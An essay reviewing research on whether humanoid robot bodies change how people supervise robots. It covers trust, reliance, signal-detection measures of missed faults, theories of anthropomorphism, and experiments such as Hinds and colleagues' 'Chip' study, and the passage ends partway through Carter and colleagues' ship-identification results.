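# Does a humanoid body make people oversee robots worse?

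## What overseeing a robot involves, and what counts as humanoid

A humanoid robot is a machine with a head, a torso and two arms that moves on legs or wheels. Engineers favour this shape mostly because a robot of human size and reach can use doors, stairs, furniture and tools made for people. In *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards*, Prather and Keller (2025) counted more than 160 humanoid models from over 120 companies, with an average height of 163 cm and an average weight of 66 kg. Their study comes from the Humanoid Study Group of the IEEE, a professional association of engineers.

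Humanoid robots make mistakes, so a worker on the line, an operator at a remote screen, or the owner at home has to supervise them. A supervisor who sees a head and two arms may watch for the mistakes a person would make and fail to stop the robot when she should. Prather and Keller list overtrust among the risks of a lifelike form. To test whether they are right, researchers need a clear idea of what the supervisor does and what makes a robot humanoid, but they have often lacked the second.

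### The supervisor's job

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system. They describe it as a loop in which the overseer monitors the system, assesses the risk, decides what to do, intervenes, and then monitors the effects. They applied the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, not to robots, but it extends easily to them. Overseeing a robot involves four steps: watching, noticing, intervening and taking responsibility.

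Suppose a humanoid is moving metal parts from a bin to a tray. To oversee it well, the supervisor has to look at the right thing at the right time, and that thing has to be visible. Gaube and colleagues point out that monitoring suffers when the relevant cues are hidden, late or scattered over several systems, and that people are bad at watching passively for long stretches anyway. A humanoid might make monitoring worse if its head draws the supervisor's eyes away from its grip.

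To notice a problem, the overseer has to pick out the cue and interpret it correctly. If the robot pauses over the tray because its software has lost track of the part, she may think it is being careful.

A supervisor can also notice a fault and not intervene. Intervening requires authority, skill, time and willingness, and she may be unwilling because she expects the robot to correct itself, as a colleague would. Intervening too often is a failure too. A supervisor who stops the robot every few minutes catches most faults, but the robot gets little work done.

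Taking responsibility means answering for the result. A supervisor does this worse when she treats a bad outcome as the robot's own doing. This step comes last, but it affects the others because, according to Gaube and colleagues, a sense of responsibility is one of the things that make people willing to step in. They also warn against giving people responsibility without the power to prevent harm. If a supervisor refuses the blame for a robot she had no means of stopping, the fault is in how her employer set up the job, not in her oversight.

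### Trust, reliance and calibration

Most research on humanlike robots measures trust rather than oversight. Finding that people trust a robot does not establish that they fail to check it.

Suppose a driver on the motorway is using a system that steers her car, and she would rate her trust in it at six out of seven. Her trust is a belief she can state. Her reliance is what she does, which in this case is leaving the system on while she watches a video. Whether that is sensible depends on how often the car drifts out of its lane. Calibration is the match between how much she relies on the car and how reliable it is. She over-relies if she keeps watching the video while the car swerves in ways she could have seen.

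Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025), in *How Can I Trust You?*, put 40 drivers in roughly this position, in a simulator with YouTube on a tablet. They asked each driver eight times per drive how much they trusted the system. In one drive, the car twice swerved hard towards the next lane, for about 20 seconds. Trust fell at once and recovered over time. Attention to the road rose when the failure began but dropped again as soon as it ended, while drivers still reported reduced trust.

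Other experiments show the same gap between the trust people report and how they behave. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) gave people an automated aid for identifying colours. Its reliability rose from 50% to 100% during the task for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. People depended on the aid more when it was more reliable, but the two groups did not differ in the trust they reported. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes a robot experiment by Salem and colleagues in which the opposite happened. People rated an erratic robot as less trustworthy but still did what it asked, even when its requests were odd.

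Psychologists often define calibration as the fit between a person's trust in a system and the system's abilities. For oversight, it is better to compare the supervisor's behaviour with the system's reliability, because a fault continues unless someone intervenes, however much trust the supervisor reports on a questionnaire.

### Missed faults and needless stops

A count of missed faults includes both those the supervisor could not tell from normal operation and those she suspected but waited to act on. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose using signal detection theory to separate the two. The theory assumes that every robot action gives the supervisor some impression that something is wrong. Faulty actions give a stronger impression on average, but some normal actions seem more suspicious than some faulty ones. The supervisor intervenes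 when the impression passes her own threshold.

Two proportions are enough to estimate how well she tells the actions apart and where she puts the threshold. The hit rate is the share of faulty actions that she stops. The false alarm rate is the share of sound actions that she stops. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is about 0.84 and z(0.05) is about −1.64. Then:

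d′ = z(hits) − z(false alarms)

c = −[z(hits) + z(false alarms)] / 2

The first number, d′, is sensitivity, or how well this supervisor can tell faulty actions from sound ones. The second, c, is her threshold. A high c means she wants a lot of evidence before she steps in, and a negative c means she steps in readily.

Take 200 robot actions, of which 10 are faulty, and three supervisors.

| Supervisor | Faulty actions stopped (of 10) | Sound actions stopped (of 190) | d′ | c |
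|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 10 | 2.46 | 0.39 |
| B | 5 | 2 | 2.31 | 1.15 |
| C | 5 | 10 | 1.62 | 0.81 |

For A, the hit rate is 0.80 and the false alarm rate is 10/190, or about 0.053. The corresponding z values are 0.84 and −1.62, which give a d′ of 2.46 and a c of 0.39.

B and C miss equally many faults, but for different reasons. B tells faulty from sound actions almost as well as A does, but is reluctant to intervene. C stops sound actions as often as A does and still misses more faults, so C's problem is mainly poorer detection. C's threshold is also higher than A's, because c is measured from the midpoint between the two kinds of action, which lie closer together for C. To catch eight faults, B would have to lower the threshold enough to make about 14 needless stops, and C enough to make more than 40. Telling B to intervene sooner is therefore good advice, while C needs a better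 view of the work, or training.

Accuracy alone would hide all this. B is correct on 193 of the 200 actions and A on 188. Someone who never presses the stop button is correct on 190, which is more than A. When faults are rare, a study that reports only the percentage of correct decisions is almost useless as a test of oversight.

Calculating the two numbers requires assuming that impressions follow normal curves of equal spread. With ten faults, the numbers are also imprecise, since one more catch would raise A's d′ from 2.46 to 2.90. If an experiment stages only one fault, researchers cannot calculate them for an individual participant.

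The design of an on-screen AI can shift people's threshold without changing their accuracy or sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor d′ differed between the groups. But people who saw the AI's recommendation needed less evidence to say that the theme was there: c was 0.19 lower than among people who worked alone, and 0.34 lower when the recommendation came with an explanation. A version that let people explore the evidence without a recommendation produced no reliable shift. People who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge made no difference to the threshold. The experiment is not evidence about humanoids, because it involved no robot and a "hit"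 meant finding a theme rather than catching a fault. But it measured people's decisions rather than their feelings, and it shows that a body could in principle change a supervisor's threshold without changing her accuracy.

### Humanlikeness and anthropomorphism

*Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference* (Phillips and de Visser, 2026) distinguishes humanlikeness from anthropomorphism, which the field has tended to conflate. Humanlikeness is the degree to which a robot's design imitates human features, behaviour or inner workings. Observers anthropomorphise a robot when they ascribe human traits or mental states to it.

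A humanlike design often leads people to see human qualities in a robot, which Phillips and de Visser call "aligned anthropomorphism." But people also ascribe intentions to ordinary computers and simple mobile robots that weren't built to look human. Some humanlike designs don't prompt this response, perhaps because their cues are incomplete or conflict. In the remaining case, the design isn't humanlike and people don't see human qualities in the machine.

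In one of their examples, a robot with eyes backs away as a person comes near. One observer concludes that it is frightened, another that it is politely making room. Both have anthropomorphised the robot. A supervisor who thinks it is being polite has no reason to look for a fault in the navigation software.

The distinction matters for remedies as well. Manufacturers can change particular design features if those cause the trouble, but if the attribution causes it, training might help, and a plain robot arm with a friendly name might cause the same trouble as a humanoid. Phillips and de Visser think attribution is probably the link between design and the trouble, with design prompting it and the robot's later behaviour strengthening or correcting it. *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (Axelsson and Shevlin, 2026) draws nearly the same distinction,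 calling what designers do "anthropomimesis", and adds that the distinction helps to settle who should answer for harm. It also cites a review of 57 studies from 2000 to 2020 by Damholdt and colleagues, who found seven definitions of anthropomorphism in use, although the most common practice was to give none.

### From a face on a box to a walking machine

The best-known measure of humanlikeness is the Anthropomorphic Robot Database, or ABOT. It records which of 18 features each of a large number of real robots has. Sixteen are humanlike, such as a nose or eyelashes, and two concern mechanical locomotion. The features fall into four groups: the face, the surface (skin, hair, clothing), the body and limbs, and mechanical locomotion. ABOT uses them to give each robot a profile and an overall score. According to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, the score runs from 0 for "not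 at all human-like" to 100 for a robot indistinguishable from a person. Researchers at TU Berlin reported 251 robots in the database when they had 300 people rate how far each one seemed able to act and to feel.

ABOT improves on picking two robots by eye and labelling one "mechanical" and the other "humanlike". But its score covers only how a robot looks when still, and movement or voice may matter more to someone who watches the robot all day. Axelsson and Shevlin object that ABOT uses design features to predict how humanlike people will find a robot, and so mixes design with perception again. Phillips, who led the work on ABOT, and de Visser accept that the measure depends on human judgement. They reply that there is no standard human to compare a robot with, so researchers have to rely on agreement among observers.

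A single score also hides differences that may matter for oversight. In earlier work that Phillips and de Visser cite, people inferred feelings, social understanding and moral sense from a robot's face alone, while arms, legs and hands led them to expect physical abilities. Two robots with similar scores could therefore mislead a supervisor in different ways.

Liu, Sadikoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Factors*, sort robots by body instead. Their full humanoid has a torso, a head with sensors, two arms that work together, humanlike hands and two legs, but it does not need a realistic face. They also describe three partial versions.

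| Class | Base | Stairs and uneven ground | Human size | Torso and arms | Dexterous hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Static | fixed | no | optional | yes | optional |
| M-Wheel | wheels | no | yes | yes | optional |
| M-Biped | legs | yes | yes | yes | no |
| M-Full | legs | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Liu and colleagues ask researchers to name the class of the robot they tested and to say how far the results carry over to the full humanoid. Few older studies do this. Phillips and de Visser show that studies of the same or closely related reactions have applied the labels "humanlike", "humanoid" and "anthropomorphic" to robots that differ widely in the number and detail of their human features. A box with a face can score ABOT points for its eyes and mouth and still fall outside all four body classes, while a walking machine with a blank visor can belong to M-Full. Both could reasonably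 be called "humanoid", but a result about one may not hold for the other.

The body also changes what can go wrong. A walking robot can fall over, which is serious at an average weight of 66 kg, while a supervisor of a fixed arm never has to watch for falls. An experiment that compares a walking humanoid with a fixed arm therefore varies both the robot's looks and its possible faults. The cleanest test keeps the task, faults and reliability the same and changes only how human the robot looks.

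### Three questions for the evidence

The first question is whether people expect a humanoid to make the kinds of errors a person would. Researchers can ask them, since this concerns beliefs. The second is whether people miss errors that no person would make. Researchers have to test this by counting which faults supervisors catch and which sound actions they interrupt, because a questionnaire can't settle it. The key evidence would be a drop in d′ for the non-human faults. The third is whether people defer too much. They might follow a humanoid's bad advice, which would appear as over-reliance, or let it carry on when they have reason to doubt it, which would appear as a higher c.

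Theorists make competing predictions about the answers, which may differ from each other. For example, a supervisor may expect a humanoid to make the kinds of errors humans make and still notice immediately that its hand has closed without grasping anything.

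## Theories of how a human-like body changes a supervisor's judgement

The usual worry about humanoids is that a supervisor will credit a robot with human traits because it looks human, and will therefore check it less. Some researchers accept this argument. Others think that looks have no lasting effect on checking, that the effect reverses after the first fault, or that a human-like body makes a robot easier to oversee. There are five accounts in all, and they differ enough that experiments can distinguish them.

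### Social rules

Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves argued in *The Media Equation* (1996) that people apply the rules of everyday social life to machines. In one experiment, Nass and his colleagues found that people are polite to computers. Participants rated a computer more favourably when that computer asked for the rating than when they answered on another machine or on paper. Nass and Moon later put such behaviour down to habit and argued that anthropomorphism, the belief that the computer is like a person, could not explain it.

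Sara Kiesler of Carnegie Mellon University and her colleagues proposed a different mechanism, in which people rely on a mental model, or working theory, of what a robot knows and why it behaves as it does. On this account, a human-like robot prompts a more human model. Lee, Lau and colleagues compared the two explanations in *Human Mental Models of Humanoid Robots* (2005). If people respond out of habit, the same cues should produce the same response in every task, whereas responses based on a mental model should change with the task and with what people know about the robot.

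Students in Hong Kong watched a video of Pearl, a mobile robot with moving lips, talking to an experimenter. Some heard it speak Cantonese and learned that a Hong Kong institute had built it. The others heard it speak English and learned that it came from New York. The students then estimated how likely the robot was to recognise various landmarks. In the first of two experiments, they gave the New York robot a 77% chance of knowing landmarks familiar to New Yorkers and a 46% chance of knowing the rest. They gave the Hong Kong robot 76% and 63%. The robot's body was the same, so the students must have judged its knowledge by its origin and language, much as they would judge a stranger's. A supervisor who reasons this way might assume that a humanoid that can fold shirts also knows not to fold a wet one.

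Hinds, Roberts and Jones (2004), in *Whose Job Is It Anyway?*, drew on both mechanisms. They predicted that people would rely more on a human-like robot than on a machine-like one, and would feel less responsible for the task. They treated reliance and responsibility separately because someone can rely on a spell checker and still be responsible for the spelling. They also thought that too little reliance on robots was a more pressing problem than too much, so they partly hoped for the increase in reliance that would worry a safety engineer.

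The account fails if supervisors who have seen the same performance record check a humanoid as often as a plain machine and feel just as responsible for its work. In signal detection terms, supervisors who delegate more should have a higher threshold, c, but the same sensitivity, d′.

There are reasons to doubt these theories. In five studies, Kiesler and Goetz found that people saw a robot mainly as a mechanism with some human traits, and did not attribute human foibles to it. People who met a playful robot formed a more positive impression of it than those who met a serious one, but cooperated with it less. The habit Nass described, of treating computers as social actors (CASA), may also wear off. In *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, Heyselaar (2023) rejects the idea for the machines on which Nass developed it. If people can stop treating desktops socially, they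 may also stop treating a humanoid socially after working beside it for a year.

### No information

Carter, Loft and Visser (2023), in *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration*, define trust differently. In their Human-Automation Trust Expectation Model (HATEM), trust is a person's confidence that she can predict when the machine will fail. She forms an expectation, compares it with what happens and revises it. Her confidence rises when the machine performs as she expected and falls when it doesn't. In the model, other factors that researchers have linked to trust matter only as far as they help her predict errors.

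Suppose a humanoid robot drops one part in twenty. A supervisor who knows this rate knows how often to expect a drop, but not when. If she discovers that it drops the oily parts, she can watch it only when it handles those. She can't learn how often it drops parts, or which ones, from its face.

Carter and colleagues expect a human look to raise ratings at first, because newcomers assume human-like abilities, and then to stop mattering as experience corrects that assumption. They cite a study in which novices trusted robots with humanlike head movements more, but only until they understood what the robots could do. Human features should improve calibration only when they help people foresee errors, as a cartoon figure might by shrugging when a partly automated car is uncertain. The results of their own experiment, on a ship-identification aid, matched their predictions.

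To refute HATEM, an experimenter would have to give people plenty of practice with two robots that differ only in looks, and still find a difference in how people check them. Carter and colleagues expect the early effect of looks to fade quickly with practice, but experience can only correct a supervisor who sees errors. If a robot fails only once a month, its looks could influence her for a long time. She is also most tempted to leave a robot unchecked when it seldom fails.

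### Disappointed expectations

Critics of the humanoid form, including the robotics researcher Kerstin Dautenhahn (cited by Hinds and colleagues), have warned that it may create unrealistic expectations. If so, the first obvious mistake should reduce people's trust in a humanoid more than in a plain machine. INSEAD Knowledge's *Could More Human AI Undermine Trust*, which is about AI in general, adds a second reason to expect a greater loss of trust. The more a system seems to act of its own accord, the more betrayed people feel when it fails, and the more readily they hold it responsible instead of its designer.

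A steeper fall in trust may not make oversight worse. A supervisor who relied too much on the humanoid before its first fault may watch it closely afterwards, and she will then err mostly by stopping it needlessly. Her threshold for stopping the robot should start higher than it would for a plain machine and end up lower. This theory is wrong if people lose the same amount of trust in both robots after the same mistake.

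Direct tests of the fall in trust have had conflicting results. Contrary to this account's prediction, de Visser and colleagues (2016) found that as advice got worse, trust fell less when the adviser was more humanlike. Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, repeated the test with 60 people and found little sign of this resilience in any agent.

The best evidence that disappointment matters comes from a study of a robot's conversation rather than its looks. In *Getting to Know Each Other* (2018), Gale Lucas and colleagues had a NAO, a humanoid about 58 cm tall, try to persuade people to accept its rankings in two tasks. A friendly chat between the tasks helped the robot recover from earlier conversational errors, but backfired when the errors came afterwards.

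*Culture, Errors, and Rapport-building Dialogue in Social Agents* (Lucas, Boberg and colleagues, 2018) compared part of that American sample with people in Japan, 198 participants in all. Each person ranked ten items by their value to a crew stranded on the moon, discussed the list with the robot and ranked the items again. The robot then swapped stories about music and travel with some participants, while the others answered the same questions from a loudspeaker. Everyone then did a second ranking task, choosing which artworks to save first from a burning museum. During this task, the robot made mistakes with some participants in about every second utterance, such as asking them to repeat themselves or answering a question they hadn't asked. The study measured the robot's influence by how far each person's ranking moved towards the robot's.

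Among the Americans, the errors reduced the robot's influence only if the chat had come first. Lucas and colleagues attribute this to a contrast effect, in which the chat lengthened the run of good performance and made the errors stand out more. Among the Japanese, the errors reduced its influence only when there had been no chat. This difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.059), and the American half reuses data from the earlier study, so it is not an independent replication. Because everyone met the same NAO, the experiments are evidence about friendly talk, not human-like bodies.

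### Matching

Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024), in *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, argue that a human-like appearance lowers people's expectations of a robot. People expect more of machines than of each other, and often assume that a machine they have never used is perfect. When a robot looks human, they judge it by the lower standard they apply to people. The supervisor is then less likely to trust the robot too much at first, and loses less trust in it after an error. Human-like talk from a mechanical-looking robot has the opposite effect, because it raises expectations further and the robot's appearance does not lower them. Lucas and colleagues advise designers to be careful about giving such a robot rapport-building conversation.

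A proper test would need four robots, combining a human-like or mechanical body with chatty or terse speech. People should expect the most from the chatty mechanical robot, and their expectations of it should then fall most sharply. The account would be wrong if people expected just as much from the chatty human-like robot.

The evidence so far is weaker than the review suggests. For the chatty mechanical robot, the review relies on the rapport experiments, which used the NAO, a robot it describes as mechanical-looking. But the 2018 paper on culture, which has the same lead author, calls the NAO "humanoid", and the robot has a head, two arms and two legs. If the NAO counts as human-looking, friendly talk backfired among Americans despite the robot's human shape, which is evidence against matching. The review also notes that the robot's recommendations were entirely correct and its errors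 superficial, so people who discounted its advice were trusting it too little and their calibration got worse.

Under both the social rules and matching theories, the supervisor treats a humanoid somewhat like a person, but the theories lead to opposite predictions about how much she trusts it at the start. People are more versatile than machines but less consistent, and which difference she has in mind probably depends on the task. A human look might lower her expectations of a robot that counts tablets, since people miscount, and raise her expectations of one that clears a kitchen table, since people do that easily and most machines can't. This is a guess, but it fits Lee and colleagues' view that people's models of a robot can vary from task to task.

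### Readability

A humanoid body might also help the supervisor predict what the robot is about to do. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, whom Hinds and colleagues quote, suggested that a large mobile robot and a person who meet in a narrow passage could settle who gives way with nods, glances and hand signals, which people already understand. Such familiar cues should also help a supervisor catch errors. If a humanoid turns its head towards the wrong bin and starts to reach for it, she can stop the robot before its hand closes. With an unfamiliar machine, she would first have to learn which movements come before which actions.

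Readability is compatible with HATEM, since Carter and colleagues allow for human features that help people predict errors. But the head has to point where the robot is looking. If a manufacturer puts the working cameras in the wrists and makes the head turn only for show, the supervisor would take the head's movement as a sign of attention, though it has nothing to do with how the robot controls its hands. That would be worse than having no head, because she might feel sure that the robot had seen an obstacle when it hadn't.

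If people can foresee a humanoid's movements more easily, supervisors should be better at telling faults from normal behaviour (a higher d′), and should stop the robot earlier, when the fault shows in its gaze or reach. They should do no better with other faults, such as a grip that is slightly too weak. This account is wrong if people foresee a humanoid's wrong reaches no better than those of an ordinary robot arm.

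### From human looks to human traits

Kiesler's version of social rules and the matching account both hold only if supervisors think of a robot in human terms because it looks human. Crowell, Deska and colleagues (2019), in *Anthropomorphism of Robots*, tested this step with 99 American undergraduates. They started from Nicholas Epley and colleagues' theory that people make sense of unfamiliar agents by using what they know about humans. That knowledge should be easier to apply the more human an agent looks.

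Each student watched a video of about three and a half minutes in which a robot demonstrated its abilities and chatted about college football. About half saw a NAO, and the rest saw a PeopleBot, a wheeled machine about 150 cm tall with cameras, speakers and grippers that vaguely suggested arms. Both robots had the same script and voice. Before the video, the experimenters told some students that the robot acted on its own and others that a person was controlling it from another room.

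Crowell and colleagues expected people to see more human traits in the humanoid NAO than in the PeopleBot, and more in an autonomous robot than in a remote-controlled one, but neither prediction held. When students ranked 14 adjectives by how well they fitted the robot, they placed words such as "thoughtful" and "jealous" higher for the PeopleBot. On a separate checklist, the robot's appearance did not reliably affect how many human qualities they ascribed to it. Students who believed that a person was in control ascribed more social qualities to the robot, both pleasant and unpleasant. Crowell and colleagues suspect that the NAO looked like a toy because it was less than half the PeopleBot's height, and that students who believed in a remote operator were describing the operator.

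The ranking is also weak because it mixed seven adjectives for human character with seven for physical behaviour, such as "agile" and "energetic". A student who moved "agile" up for the NAO, a small robot with arms and legs, had to move another adjective down. The students may therefore have found the NAO livelier rather than less human. On another questionnaire, they rated it the more expressive of the two robots.

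The experiment is therefore poor evidence that a human shape makes people see fewer human traits in a robot, but it does count against the assumption that a head, arms and legs reliably make them see more. Webb's *Interactions with Pseudo Sapiens* similarly found that people credited artificial agents with much the same kind of mind whatever their looks or behaviour, and seemed to base trust more on performance. *Physical anthropomorphism (but not gender presentation) influences trust in household robots* (Holbrook, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2025) did find that a human-like body affects trust, though people can trust a robot more without seeing human traits in it.

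If people often don't attribute human traits to a robot that looks human, Kiesler's version of social rules and the matching account both lose their mechanism. Nass's version still holds because it relies on habit, which requires no belief about the robot and would not show up in a questionnaire about traits. HATEM and readability don't depend on these attributions either.

### The predictions compared

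The table compares a humanoid with a plain machine that does the same work equally well. For the matching theory, both robots talk in a human-like way. Hinds and colleagues explicitly stated their prediction about responsibility, and Carter and colleagues did the same for ratings and accuracy of use. Most entries on error detection are inferences from the proposed mechanisms.

| Account | Trust ratings | Checking | Error detection | Supervisor's sense of responsibility |
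|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social rules | higher | less | more missed faults, fewer needless stops | weaker |
| No information (HATEM) | higher at first, then the same | the same after practice | the same after practice | no prediction |
| Disappointed expectations | higher, then lower after a fault | less, then more after a fault | more missed faults at first, more needless stops later | weaker if the robot seems to act of its own accord |
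| Matching | lower at first, steadier after a fault | more at first | fewer missed faults at first | no prediction |
| Readability | no prediction | better timed | higher d′ for faults visible in gaze or reach | no prediction |

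## Experiments on handing decisions and responsibility to human-like robots

According to the social rules account, people who work with a human-like robot should rely on it more and feel less responsible for the result. Hinds and colleagues tested both predictions and found clear support only for the one about responsibility. Most later experiments have measured whether people trust a machine or follow its advice, and a human-like body has usually made little difference to either.

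### A partner called Chip

Hinds and colleagues asked 292 students to each spend about 20 minutes collecting parts in a mock depot with a partner named Chip. The student read out items from a list, Chip identified the cabinet and drawer that held each one, and the student fetched the parts and put them in a bin on Chip's tray. For about a third of the students, Chip was a man. For the rest, Chip was a wheeled robot that the same man secretly drove from the next room, watching through a camera in its head and speaking through its loudspeaker. Forty-two of the students who worked with the robot suspected that it wasn't autonomous, but leaving them out didn't change the pattern of results.

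The two robots were the same machine with different covers. With the human-like cover, it had a face, ears, hair, arms and legs, and wore a denim shirt, khaki trousers and a baseball cap, much as the man did. The other cover made it look like an angular silver box. The voice and script were the same for both, so the comparison isolates the effect of appearance better than most comparisons do. The written instructions also introduced Chip as the student's supervisor, peer or subordinate.

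The researchers built five problems into the task. In one, a drawer held too few parts of the right colour, and the student could ask Chip whether another colour would do. Hinds and colleagues measured reliance by using video to score whether students consulted Chip when a problem came up and Chip had better information than they did. Every pair then received the same invented scores for the four bins, ranging from 72% to 100%, so that students had both successes and failures to explain. Finally, the students rated how responsible they had felt and how much of the credit and blame belonged to Chip.

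| Measure | Human-like robot | Machine-like robot | p | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt responsibility (1–7) | 4.64 | 5.02 | .01 | 0.37 |
| Credit given to the robot (1–7) | 4.50 | 4.13 | .004 | 0.41 |
| Blame given to the robot (1–7) | 3.39 | 3.30 | .63 | 0.07 |
| Reliance (1–5) | 4.60 | 4.42 | .18 | 0.21 |

The last column gives the effect size d, which is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of individual scores (the pooled standard deviation). For responsibility, the averages differed by 0.38 and the pooled standard deviation was about 1.04 (from 1.16 and 0.90), so d is 0.37. This is a modest effect. If you picked one student at random from each group, the one with the silver box would have felt more responsible about 60% of the time.

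The gap was widest when Chip was a subordinate, the role closest to a robot under human oversight. Students' sense of responsibility averaged 5.24 with the machine-like subordinate and 4.62 with the human-like one (d of about 0.66). The gap was only 0.24 points for peers and 0.28 for supervisors. Hinds and colleagues had predicted that people would feel most responsible with a machine-like subordinate because they would treat it as a tool. That group did score higher than the other robot groups combined (p = .01), but each group had only 32 or 33 people, so the d of 0.66 is a rough estimate.

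It's less clear that the students felt less responsible because they were treating the human-like robot as a person. If they were, a real person should have had at least as strong an effect. But students who worked with the man rated their responsibility at 4.81, between the ratings for the two robots. The box may have raised students' sense of responsibility as much as the human-like robot lowered it. Hinds and colleagues also counted words such as "we" and "our" as a sign that students identified with the human-like robot. Students used these words slightly less often with the human-like robot than with the box, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

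The human-like robot also wasn't very human. In a pilot study, 94 people on a university plaza each met one of the two robots and rated its humanlikeness on a seven-point scale. The clothed robot averaged 3.69 and the box 2.90. The difference was reliable, but both scores were below the midpoint of 4. Hinds and colleagues suggest that a more human robot, such as Honda's walking ASIMO, might have had a stronger effect on reliance. Their result is therefore weak evidence about today's humanoids in either direction.

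### Feeling less responsible and checking less

Students answered questions about responsibility, such as whether they felt ownership of the task and whether good performance depended on them. A student could answer "not much" to both and still count every connector that went into the bin. Felt responsibility and reliance were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −.06.

Responsibility plausibly affects how much people check. Hinds and colleagues cite research suggesting that people who feel accountable consider more alternatives before they decide. But they didn't test that link in the experiment, because they didn't measure whether students caught Chip's mistakes.

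The reliance score doesn't show whether students relied on Chip too much. Students earned points for consulting Chip when Chip knew more, so a student with a perfect score was using her partner sensibly. Testing for over-reliance would have required cases in which Chip was wrong and the student could have known. One of the five problems came close, since Chip supposedly misheard the student and directed her to the wrong drawer, but the published averages don't separate that problem from the others.

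The experiment does not rule out an effect of appearance on reliance. Students averaged 4.58 out of 5 across all the groups, which left little room for the human-like body to raise the score. With roughly 90 people per robot, the 95% confidence interval around the d of 0.21 runs from about −0.1 to 0.5, which includes both zero and the effect that the experiment found for responsibility.

The closest thing to a measure of checking is the number of factual questions students asked, which averaged 2.58 with the human-like robot and 3.45 with the box. This difference could easily be due to chance (p = .26). If it is real, fewer questions might mean less checking, or, as Hinds and colleagues think, that students assumed the human-like robot already shared more of their knowledge.

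Hinds and colleagues recommend machine-like robots for work in which the robot is likely to be unreliable. That's a sensible precaution if it only requires giving the robot a plainer exterior. Their evidence shows that people feel more responsible when working with a machine-like robot, but it doesn't establish whether they supervise it better.

The robot's rank affected blame more than its looks did. Students blamed robot supervisors more (3.83) than robot peers (3.07) or subordinates (3.13), and gave them less credit. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* reports a similar pattern in an experiment with the small humanoid NAO. When the robot was their supervisor, people put more of the responsibility for failures on it and took less themselves than when it was their subordinate or peer. An employer who wants workers to take responsibility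 for a humanoid's output might therefore benefit from making its junior status clear.

### Trust in humanoids and plain machines

Some experiments have compared two robot bodies and measured only how much people trusted each. In *Playing Pairs with Pepper*, Yaseen and Lohan (2018) had 20 people at Heriot-Watt University play a matching game. Ten played with Pepper, a humanoid with a face, and ten with Husky, an industrial-style robot. Players turned over blocks to find six pairs of fruit and could ask the robot for help, which was wrong 3% of the time.

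Average trust in Pepper rose from 2.8 before the game to 3.9 afterwards, a significant increase (p = .04). Trust in Husky rose from 3.1 to 3.9, which was not significant (p = .18). Yaseen and Lohan concluded that the more human-like a robot is, the more people trust it.

Their data don't support that conclusion, because both robots finished on 3.9. A significant increase for one robot and a non-significant increase for the other don't show a significant difference between the robots. The two increases differ by 0.3 points, and the reported tests imply a standard error of about 0.7 for that difference, so it could easily be due to chance. Pepper also answered aloud, while Husky displayed its answers on a screen, so even a real difference in trust might not have been caused by the body. Most players agreed that facial features helped them to trust the robot, but people often misjudge what has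 influenced them.

Two experiments in virtual factories are closer to a supervisor's work. Both studied cobots, or collaborative robots, designed to work next to people. In *Exploring the Effect of Anthropomorphic Design on Trust in Industrial Robots*, Wittmann (2024) had 65 people do final assembly with either a mechanical cobot or a human-like version. Trust rose over the session in both groups, and the median ratings did not differ significantly between them.

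That null result makes it unlikely that a human-like design greatly changes people's trust in a cobot, but it doesn't rule out a modest effect. If the two groups were about equal in size, an experiment with 65 people would have only about a one-in-three chance of detecting an effect of 0.37, the size that Hinds and colleagues found for responsibility. It could reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 or more.

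In a larger follow-up, a human-like design did have an effect, but it unexpectedly increased people's emotional distrust of a cobot. In *Fostering trust in human-robot interaction via perspective-taking and anthropomorphism*, Wittmann, Xie and Kirchner-Krath (2026) gave 155 people either a human-like or a robotic-looking cobot in an industrial simulation game. Some of them also did an exercise in seeing the task from the cobot's side and exploring its inner workings, which raised their considered trust in it. Wittmann and colleagues suggest that people who see a cobot as human-like also start to suspect it of bad intentions.

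Both experiments rely on what people reported, so we can't tell whether a suspicious worker would watch a robot more closely, stop it needlessly, or do neither. Fear of a cobot's motives also wouldn't help a worker notice mistakes such as a crooked screw. The matching account also predicts lower initial trust in a human-looking robot, but because of lower expectations rather than suspicion.

### Trust ratings and accurate use of advice

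Carter and colleagues measured trust and how well people used a machine's advice. In their experiment, 93 students looked through a simulated submarine periscope at 96 ships and identified each one's type and heading. An automated adviser called SAM proposed an answer, which the student could accept or replace. SAM was always right in clear weather, right half the time in haze and always wrong in fog, which made it right 50% of the time overall. The students knew that SAM performed poorly in haze and fog, and they learned after every ship whether their own answer was correct.

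Some students saw SAM as a picture of a humanoid robot. Carter and colleagues had chosen it from ten robot images because people in a survey thought it looked the most competent and trustworthy. Other students saw a camera lens modelled on HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Each group of students also heard one of three voices. The first was monotone, the second rose and fell in pitch at random, and the third rose in pitch, as in a question, only on the part of SAM's answer that was wrong.

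| Version of SAM | Average trust rating | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Camera lens | 4.93 | 2.87 |
| Humanoid picture | 4.93 | 3.06 |
| Monotone voice | 4.55 | 2.06 |
| Random changes of pitch | 4.90 | 2.16 |
| Informative changes of pitch | 5.39 | 4.54 |

In calculating d′, a hit is accepting correct advice and a false alarm is accepting wrong advice. d′ would be the same if rejecting wrong advice counted as a hit, so it also measures how well people caught SAM's errors.

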